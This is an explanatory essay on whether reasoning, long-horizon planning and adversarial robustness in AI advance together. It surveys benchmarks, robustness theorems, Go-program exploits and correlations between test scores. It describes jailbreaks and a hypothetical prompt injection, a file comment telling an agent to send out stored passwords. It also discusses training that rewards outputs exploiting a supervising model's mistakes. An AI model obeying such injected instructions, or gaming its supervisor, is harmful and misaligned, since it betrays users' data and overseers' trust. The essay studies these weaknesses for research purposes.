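# Whether reasoning, long-horizon planning and resistance to attack in AI improve together or separately

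## The three capabilities and the ways they could be connected

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for general reasoning, long-horizon planning and adversarial robustness. General reasoning means solving problems in many subjects by drawing inferences. Long-horizon planning means choosing and carrying out many steps that depend on one another to reach a goal, and adjusting the plan when necessary. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to attack, means continuing to behave as intended when someone designs an input to make the system fail.

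A single unsolved problem may limit reasoning, long-horizon planning and resistance to attack, in which case solving it would improve all three. Alternatively, each may need its own research, data and money. Which of these is true is an open question, and people often confuse it with the question of whether a useful system must have all three capabilities at once.

### Language models and agents

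Most of the systems discussed here are language models or software that developers build around them. The first of the two main training stages is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does little else. The *LLM literacy series*, a university explainer, gives the example of someone who writes that work is overwhelming and asks what to do. A base model treats the message as text to continue, because nothing in its training marked it as a conversation.

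Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards some and penalises others, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make rewarded outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from rewards that a program can verify, as in mathematics or code. Developers choose what to reward, so they can in principle train for one capability without training for the others.

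An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a code terminal. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result so the model can choose the next one.

### What the tests measure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates reasoning with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it meets the grinder, and stays dry until it drowns. A model that answers at once proposes a sugar cube and forces every clue to fit. A model with reasoning training first writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought". It tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean. The computation a model uses for these steps before answering is called inference-time compute.

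Researchers usually score reasoning by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed set. Two common sets are MMLU, which covers undergraduate subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Accuracy is easy to compute, but a high score may reflect memory rather than reasoning if the questions were in the training data.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning includes planning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for assessing artificial general intelligence, defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles. It classes planning separately as an executive function, along with abilities such as suppressing a habitual response. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning as solving novel problems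 that learned habits alone cannot solve, and it includes planning. Under that definition, a better planner is automatically a somewhat better reasoner. Researchers therefore need separate tests for reasoning and planning to find out whether the two improve together, or part of the answer will reflect how the abilities were classified.

A typical planning task is to repair a large piece of software in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes long tasks this way in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

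The simplest score is the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes. METR converts success rates into a length of task, the time horizon, by a method that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced with a set of 170 tasks. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and for most of them METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Agents attempt the same tasks, six times each in METR's current procedure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which in effect has the form

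p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The same curve gives the horizons for other success rates. For example, if h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A note from METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon for other work may be quite different. Equal ratios of time also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted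 the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A time horizon also measures more than planning. The agent that fails to repair the software may have lost track of its earlier attempts, or it may have misunderstood a single error message. Both failures receive the same score, and much of the experimental work on planning is an attempt to distinguish them.

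Robustness research began largely with images. In *Unsolved ML safety problems*, Hendrycks (2021) describes the standard case: someone alters a picture very slightly, and a neural network that had classified it correctly now confidently misclassifies it. Hendrycks distinguishes this from rare natural events, such as an ambulance in front of a green light. These are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use, and no attacker chose them to cause a mistake.

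Attackers target language models mainly with words. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide help its developer has trained or set it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads. Suppose the agent repairing the software opens a file where a stranger has left a comment telling it to send the stored passwords to an outside address. A robust agent would finish the repair without sending the passwords.

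The usual measure of resistance to attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. A lower rate is better, which makes it awkward to compare with accuracy and time horizon, where higher is better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the share of attacks that fail.

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. If each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker who can try twenty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who has the model's weights and source code is also in a stronger position than one who can only send queries. A model can also have a low attack success rate because it isn't very useful. A model that refuses every request is very hard to jailbreak, and a weak agent may fail to carry out an attacker's hidden instruction for the same reason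 it fails to carry out the user's. Researchers therefore need to measure ordinary usefulness too before they can interpret a low rate as robustness.

### Four hypotheses

The *shared cause* hypothesis holds that all three capabilities depend on the same underlying ability, or on solving the same open problem. One candidate is the ability to generalise to situations unlike the training data. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence is a partial model for this idea. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) summarises the theory as a hierarchy with a single general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. The theory allows for both a common factor and considerable independence among the abilities below it, and the same could be true of AI systems.

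Under *separate work*, each capability improves only when developers work on it specifically. Training a model on mathematics would make it better at mathematics, but it would be just as likely as before to lose track of its plans or follow instructions in strangers' comments.

*One-way dependence* means that progress in one capability brings progress in another, but not the reverse. Planning might depend on reasoning this way, because an agent can hardly carry out a plan if it cannot work out the individual steps. Many hard questions, however, can be answered without a long plan.

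In a *trade-off*, improving one capability makes another worse. For example, a model that treats every instruction in a document as suspect will resist prompt injection, but it may also ignore instructions its user wanted it to follow. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) calls the loss of ordinary performance a "robustness tax".

The table lists what researchers should observe if each hypothesis is true. Its example of one-way dependence is planning that depends on reasoning.

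| Hypothesis | Scores compared across models | An experiment that changes one capability | Training on one capability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Models that lead on one capability lead on the others, whoever built them | A change that reaches the underlying ability moves all three | The other two improve without training of their own |
| Separate work | Scores follow investment, so profiles are uneven wherever developers' priorities differ | Only the targeted capability moves | The other two stay where they were |
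| One-way dependence | Some models reason well and plan badly; none plans well and reasons badly | Weakening reasoning weakens planning; weakening planning leaves reasoning intact | Training on reasoning improves planning; training on planning does not improve reasoning |
| Trade-off | Among models of similar size and date, a higher score on one goes with a lower score on another | Raising one lowers another | Another capability gets worse |

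Comparisons across models are the easiest evidence to get, because the scores already exist. Ren and colleagues rank models by general capability and by a safety score, then compute how closely the two rankings agree. A high correlation suggests that the safety test largely measures general capability, while a low one, which they define as below 40%, suggests that it measures something distinct. A negative correlation suggests that safety gets worse as models become more capable.

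A correlation between scores doesn't show that the capabilities depend on each other. A rich developer can spend more on everything, so its newest model may have more computation behind it, better data and more safety training than last year's. All three scores would then rise together even if each capability needed entirely separate work. Ren and colleagues also correlate safety scores with training compute, which shows how closely a test tracks the size of the training run, but there is no comparable public figure for spending on safety staff or attack data. General progress can also hide a trade-off. FAR.AI describes the possibility of "overshooting", where a developer builds a system more capable than necessary and gives up some of the surplus for robustness. Capability and robustness scores would then both be higher than in the previous generation, even though the added robustness had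 reduced capability.

Experiments avoid the problem of budgets by keeping the model fixed and changing one thing about its situation. An experimenter might give an agent a finished plan and test whether the agent can follow it, or let a model write a longer chain of thought and then attack the model. Changing only one thing is hard. Extra inference-time compute may help a model both reason and plan, so a gain in both would not show that one depends on the other. A negative result can also mislead, because a small change to the prompt may not affect an underlying ability that the capabilities share.

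Training experiments come closest to showing whether the three capabilities improve together, but it is hard to train one capability alone. Long programming tasks contain many small inferences, so an agent that trains on them also practises reasoning. When training on one capability weakens another, the cause can be unclear. Narrow training can overwrite unrelated skills, so a model that becomes easier to attack after training on mathematics may have suffered from the narrowness of the training rather than from any conflict between mathematics and robustness.

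Different hypotheses may hold for different pairs of capabilities. Reasoning and planning could share a cause while resistance to attack needs separate work, or planning could depend on reasoning and trade off against resistance to attack. Asking about one pair at a time is usually clearer.

### Advancing together and being needed together

The joint requirement is the claim that a useful system needs all three capabilities, however developers obtain each one. It is compatible with every hypothesis in the table. A car needs both an engine and brakes, but work on the engine does not improve the brakes.

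Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with a serious weakness in any one of the ten mental faculties in their framework will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system that cannot plan, for example, would probably struggle with long tasks. They add that researchers still have to demonstrate these links empirically. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* similarly argues that an extreme deficit in one domain of human intelligence typically impairs a person's functioning as a whole.

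The method used to combine scores can reveal or hide a weakness in one capability. Suppose a system scores 0.9 for reasoning, 0.9 for planning and 0.1 for robustness. Its ordinary average is 0.63. Its geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 0.43, because this method lets high scores compensate less for a low one. If the weakest capability alone decides whether anyone can use the system, the right figure is 0.1. Neither Burnell and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues include resistance to attack among their ten headings, so a system could do well on both frameworks and still obey an attacker's instructions hidden in a file comment.

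Whether an AI system needs all three capabilities depends on its job. A program that searches for proofs on a closed network needs reasoning and perhaps planning, but it receives no input from strangers. An agent that reads a company's incoming email receives such input all day. If that agent plans well but an email tricks it into leaking passwords, the failure shows that the job required resistance to attack, but not whether more reasoning training would have provided it.

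### Why the answer matters

If the three capabilities shared a cause, forecasters could use rising accuracy on question sets, which are quick to run, to predict when agents will manage week-long projects and withstand attack. If the capabilities need separate work, each requires its own forecast, and agents will be able to do jobs that require all three only when the slowest has developed. In that case, someone who extrapolates from question-set scores alone will expect useful autonomous agents too early.

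Robustness and capability can be positively correlated across models and still improve at different rates. FAR.AI proposed comparing their scaling laws, the curves that relate a score to a model's size or to the amount of data and computation used to train it. If robustness rises more slowly than capability, the gap between them widens even though both are improving. If they rise at similar rates, the gap stays constant, and if robustness rises faster, the gap closes.

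How these capabilities are connected affects where safety research can make a difference. Ren and colleagues use the term "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that raise safety more than they raise other properties of a system. If ordinary capability work also improves resistance to attack, a laboratory that devotes a team to the subject gains a little time at most. If it does not, that team may be the only source of progress. FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that safety researchers had often assumed resistance would improve with capability.

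That assumption matters because many plans for keeping AI under control use one model to supervise another. The supervisor scores the outputs of the model in training, and training favours whatever scores highly, including outputs that exploit the supervisor's mistakes. A supervisor that reasons well but is easy to fool would therefore reward the wrong behaviour. If only later, more capable systems are robust, developers will have to rely on vulnerable supervisors until then. If making models more robust also makes them less capable, developers will have a commercial reason to settle for less robustness, and research that reduces the loss of capability would be more useful than research that only shows how to gain robustness by accepting that loss.

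## Theoretical arguments for a shared problem and for separate ones

The main theoretical argument that poor reasoning, poor long-horizon planning and vulnerability to attack share a cause is that current models learn patterns that hold in their training data but fail outside it. This leads to wrong inferences on altered exam questions, and to plans that collapse when an agent reaches an unfamiliar state during a long task. Attackers deliberately look for inputs on which these patterns fail.

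### One weakness behind three kinds of failure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this argument since 1998, when he experimented with small three-layer neural networks. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he recounts that the networks generalised modestly near their training examples and made systematic errors far from them. He calls the distant cases outliers and equates the problem with what researchers now call distribution shift. One of his examples is a car crash involving an overturned double trailer, which a self-driving system may never have seen in training. A person can avoid such a trailer without having seen one before, because the rule against driving into large objects covers it. Marcus argues that neural networks have no good way to acquire such general rules.

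In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus applied the argument to a planning puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may not put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 and eight take 255. Researchers at Apple found that a Claude model solved fewer than 80% of seven-disc puzzles and almost no eight-disc ones, and that giving a model the solution algorithm did not help. Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, and readers replied that other models had solved eight- and nine-disc puzzles for them. A single mistake also ruins the solution, so accumulated small errors, rather than unfamiliar states, could explain part of the collapse.

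For resistance to attack, the clearest case comes from the board game Go. In 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15. He used a strategy that researchers had developed to exploit such programs and that works poorly against strong human players. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus took the result as a sign that the program could not extend what it had learned to styles of play outside its training set.

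François Chollet, who created the Keras library, had already offered one explanation for the limits of all three capabilities. *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras Blog, 2017) describes a deep learning model as a chain of smooth geometric transformations that maps inputs to outputs. Such a model needs a dense sample of examples, and its answers soon stop making sense as inputs move away from those examples. Chollet called this "local generalization". He concluded that reasoning and long-term planning were out of reach however much data developers collected, and he treated adversarial examples as evidence of the same brittleness. He also wrongly predicted that nobody could train such a model to turn a product description into working code, which AI agents now do.

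The third edition of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, keeps the diagnosis but narrows it. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because it had memorised the answer to the trick question in which the weights are equal. Chollet attributes such errors to models' inability to recombine what they know while answering. He designed ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that each follow their own rule, to test whether a model can do this. Between 2019 and 2025 base models grew about 50,000-fold, but their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet regards this as the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model. Researchers can test his revised account, because if the inability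 to adapt was the shared cause, systems that adapt while they work should also plan better and resist attack better.

Mathematical results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the argument, that a model can only reapply what it has stored. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, with the help of Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers whose proof was in no training set. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. A month earlier, *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) had argued that OpenAI's new mathematical results might not generalise at all from mathematics, where software can check each answer, to other fields.

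A weaker form, in which models can solve new problems but do so unreliably, has better support. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models clearly outperform ordinary language models on simple problems, but their scores still fluctuate strongly when a problem's wording or numbers change without changing its structure or difficulty.

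Even if poor generalisation lies behind all three kinds of failure, they might still need separate fixes. Marcus wrote in *GPT-5* (2025) that distribution shift "has never been solved", but the term describes where a model fails without explaining why. A car's vision system and a Go program could both fail on unfamiliar inputs for unrelated reasons. The usual remedy also works case by case. Chollet complains that developers patch failing prompts one at a time, and that the patched prompts fail again after small changes. Similarly, adding pictures of overturned trailers to the vision system's training data does not improve the Go program.

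### Fragile patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested a more exact mechanism for attacks on image classifiers. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point towards the right label. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not they are robust. A classifier therefore picks up faint patterns that people cannot see, and an attacker can reverse them with a change that people also cannot see.

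The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, and a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The fragile patterns were the only useful link between the images and their new labels, so those patterns must also be present in ordinary photographs.

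In a stricter version, all the images of one class received the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would have learned to be wrong every time, yet the classifier trained on these labels got 43.7% right. In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust model uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with substantial resistance to attack.

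These findings fit one part of the shared-cause argument, since models do learn any pattern that predicts the answer in training, but they fit another part badly. The fragile patterns also hold on new photographs, so they are not accidents of the training set, and a model that uses them is more accurate in ordinary conditions. Better generalisation of the ordinary kind would therefore leave the vulnerability in place, or even increase it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers have to build in the human view of which changes should not matter.

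They also accept that attacks may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than fragile features. If both kinds exist, vulnerability has more than one source even among image classifiers.

### Average error and worst-case error

The case for treating robustness as its own problem begins with what the scores measure. Let L(x, y; θ) be the loss, a number that says how wrong a model with weights θ is on input x when the right answer is y. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small:

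A(θ) = E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Here E is the average over pairs (x, y) from the distribution D that produces the data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the adversarial version as

W(θ) = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. For each input the attacker picks the most damaging change, and only then does the formula take the average. The attacker can always leave an input alone, so W is never smaller than A.

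If the loss simply counts mistakes, W splits into two parts. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary. If a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong and an attacker can flip another 50%, its robust error is 52%. Correcting every ordinary mistake without moving the other images away from the boundary would lower the robust error only to 50%.

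Distribution shift, where D changes but nobody chose the change to make the model fail, lies between these cases. A model could handle almost every shift it meets in use and still fail on the rare input that an attacker searches for.

Training that lowers A might also lower W, so the formulas alone do not show that the capabilities are separate. Theorists have therefore looked for conditions under which a low W requires something that a low A does not.

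### Three theorems about the cost of robustness

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which the cost is ordinary accuracy. Each input has one reliable feature, which matches the label with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, so it leans very slightly towards the right label. They proved that any classifier with an ordinary error of at most e has a robust accuracy of at most

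e · p / (1 − p)

against an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03·y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The shift is tiny compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1, but it moves the mean of the average to −0.03·y, so a classifier that relies on the average is now wrong 99.9% of the time.

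No classifier, however sophisticated, can avoid this trade-off. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the reliable feature points the wrong way and the weak features point the right way. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. The attacker then creates the same kind of conflict in the 95% of inputs where the reliable feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% with or without the attack.

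More data would not change this result, but it does depend on the reliable feature being imperfect and on the attacker being able to reverse all the weak ones. Ilyas and colleagues point to similar problems in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training does not find it and adversarial training does. The trade-off therefore occurs in some data sets, whereas the need to train specifically for robustness is more general. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful.

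Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, examined the number of examples. In their main model, the inputs of each class form a round cloud in d dimensions, and the two clouds sit on opposite sides of the origin. They set the overlap so that one example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples that a robust classifier needs lies between

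c · ε² · √d / log d and c′ · ε² · √d

where c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower figure, no learning algorithm does appreciably better under attack than a coin toss. For 10,000 dimensions √d is 100, so a fixed ε makes robust learning roughly a hundred times as demanding, leaving aside the constants and the logarithm.

The proof uses one fixed change for each class, so the bound also covers shifts not tailored to a particular classifier. It therefore separates ordinary accuracy from robustness to both attacks and severe distribution shift, which is consistent with the arguments of Marcus and Chollet. The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of those values needs no more examples for robustness than for accuracy. Experiments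 on real images showed a similar contrast in 2018. A network reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a network withstood attacks on all its training images but on only 47% of new ones.

The cost in Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, is model size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that the model is smooth and that small changes to an input have small effects. They proved that a model with P parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

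√(n·d / P)

About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but the constant is then around √d. Keeping it near 1 takes about n·d parameters.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. One fixed function with Lipschitz constant K therefore fits n random labels with a probability of at most about exp(−n·d/K²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly exp(P) different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if P is at least about n·d/K², which rearranges to the bound.

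Bubeck and Sellke also estimated that robust classification on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, though they called this estimate highly speculative. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so if the estimate is right, robustness on ImageNet required larger models. The theorem shows that size is necessary, but it does not guarantee that ordinary training of a large model will find one of the smooth solutions.

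*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops Bubeck and Sellke's assumption about the data and proves only the weaker bound √(n/P), which leaves open the possibility that about n parameters are enough for some distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have extended such laws from squared error to a broad family of losses that includes the common ones for classification. The paper also tries to connect smoothness with robustness to attacks on new inputs, a link Bubeck and Sellke left open.

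### How far the theorems apply to language models

All three theorems concern models that sort or score points in a numerical space, and attackers who can move those points only slightly. But someone attacking a language model can rewrite a whole document, and there is no agreed set Δ of allowed changes to text. The theorems apply most closely to language models that also accept images, because an attacker can adjust pixels by small amounts.

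The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved has a plausible counterpart in text. An agent that repairs software often has to follow instructions in the project's files, such as how to run the tests. If an attacker's instructions look exactly like the project's own, an agent that follows the project's will also follow the attacker's. Extra information, such as a trustworthy record of who wrote each line, removes the conflict. Whether an agent must become less useful to become more robust therefore depends on what it can find out about its inputs.

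The results on data and size carry over less directly to language models. These models train on enormous amounts of text, but little of it resembles a carefully optimised attack, so the total amount is weak evidence that they have enough of the right examples. Bubeck and Sellke's bound applies only to a model that fits its training data more closely than the noise in the labels justifies. Large language models often train on most of their text only once, so they may never fit it that closely. Bubeck and Sellke also note that stopping training early could avoid the need for a larger model.

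### An attacker who keeps trying

A low average failure rate protects ordinary users much better than it protects against attackers, who can keep trying. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each attack has an independent 0.5% chance of success (q), the chance that at least one of 200 attempts (k) succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Someone who makes 200 ordinary requests of a model with the same failure rate will see about one bad answer, but one failure may be all an attacker needs. After 1,000 attempts the attacker's chance of success is over 99%, and to hold it to 10% a developer would have to cut q to about 1 in 9,500. Similar arithmetic applies to long tasks when a single mistake can ruin the whole task, but the steps of a task are not chosen to exploit the agent's weak points.

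Real attempts are rarely independent. If they all rely on the same trick, they may fail together, and a developer who notices them can block the account or repair the flaw. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research non-profit FAR.AI reports that a Go player on its team needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt a known exploit to a different program and beat it frequently.

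### Whether general progress will be enough

The same essay argues against expecting general progress to solve robustness. Its main evidence is KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo itself. The opponent beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because they are trained solely to beat an opponent and they search through possible continuations before each move. Search stopped an early version of the attack when KataGo examined only 32 positions. A later version still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

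Marcus attributed this vulnerability to unfamiliar positions. FAR.AI further concluded that being highly skilled at a task does not make a system robust at it, even with much more computation. The example cannot show whether this holds for more general systems. FAR.AI's evidence for those was that language models remained exploitable after adversarial training, but it was writing before reasoning models existed. It also expected progress in AI to help both attackers and defenders.

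FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers solve robustness before transformative AI, on which much of the world economy would depend. It gave a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never do. "Solved" here means only that nobody can in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI based much of the 45% on the money that companies and governments would then spend on robustness, and on AI making the research cheaper. Such a solution would still come from separate work on robustness.

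The opposing view is that a model which understands its situation will recognise an attack. For example, an agent that reasons well about a software repair should notice that a request for stored passwords is unrelated. FAR.AI took this possibility seriously, noting that general pre-training makes image classifiers more robust. It also noted that KataGo is known to misjudge positions that require careful counting, so its vulnerability to attack may come from incompetence that better systems will outgrow. But the model must judge whether it is being attacked, and an attacker can choose inputs that make this judgement fail too, just as confidence tricksters deceive some people who understand their situations well.

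McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, offer a theory of when longer reasoning helps a model resist attack. It gives the model more opportunity to apply a developer's security rule, such as an instruction to ignore any text between two markers. This would explain why Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced many text jailbreaks. The benefit shrinks under stronger attacks, including altered images. McDonald and colleagues suggest that these inputs are so unlike the training data that the model can no longer follow instructions about them, however long it reasons. They predict that extra reasoning adds more resistance when the parts of an attacked input more closely resemble the training data, and that adversarial training increases this resemblance.

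Their hypothesis treats distribution shift as central, as Marcus and Chollet do, but does not imply that better reasoning alone produces robustness. Better reasoning would protect a model that already has some resistance to an attack but do little for one that has none. Developers would have to provide that initial resistance by other means, for each kind of attack that differs enough from the training data.

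## Whether scores on different tests rise together across models

Published test scores offer a first check on these theories. Models that lead on one test of knowledge, mathematics, programming or agent work usually lead on the others too. But a model could lead on all of them for several different reasons, and most of the dispute is about which reasons apply.

### Two ways to measure agreement between tests

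Suppose that five invented models take three tests and get these percentages right:

| Model | Science questions | Mathematics | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 85 | 80 | 40 |

A rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order in which two tests place the models. With n models and no ties, Spearman's version is

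ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here science and mathematics disagree only about B and C, whose ranks each differ by one, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Science and agent tasks disagree only about D and E, which also gives 0.9. Mathematics and agent tasks disagree about both pairs, and their correlation is 0.8.

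Principal component analysis analyzes all the tests together. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among the models, then the one that captures the most of what is left, and so on. If we use the ranks as scores to keep the arithmetic simple, the first component accounts for 91% of the variation. It gives the three tests almost equal weights (0.59, 0.57 and 0.57), so it is close to a plain average. The second component accounts for 7% and subtracts the mathematics rank from the agent-task rank, so C and D score high on it. If one company had built both C and D, an observer might guess that it gave agents priority over mathematics.

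The two methods are closely related. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1)·r) / k

A high typical correlation between tests and a dominant first principal component are largely the same finding. Many researchers use factor analysis instead of principal component analysis, to model only the variation that the tests share.

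### One dimension holds most of the variation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other" and computed the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, so a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs have as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are rough. Epoch's page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. If all 17 correlated at 0.73, the first principal component would account for about 75% of the variation.

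The pattern continues among recent systems. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that for 44 of the newer systems in Epoch's table, published scores on other benchmarks put pairs of systems in the right order 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Epoch condenses such scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

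1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues chose a single capability number for simplicity and say plainly that real capabilities do not reduce to one. The index therefore assumes a general dimension, and only its fit to the data counts as evidence for one. The fit is good: on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. The capability number also tracks METR's time horizons closely, with an R² of 0.85.

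An earlier paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), also linked ordinary tests to agent work by predicting GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks from its scores on simple benchmarks. The paper used only weaker models to fit the prediction, and programming ability contributed most to it.

A single number misses some differences between developers' models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Greg Burnham searched for such patterns more systematically in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted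 for about half the variance and gave the main benchmarks positive weights of similar size. That is less than 75%, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and Burnham had to estimate missing scores from similar models.

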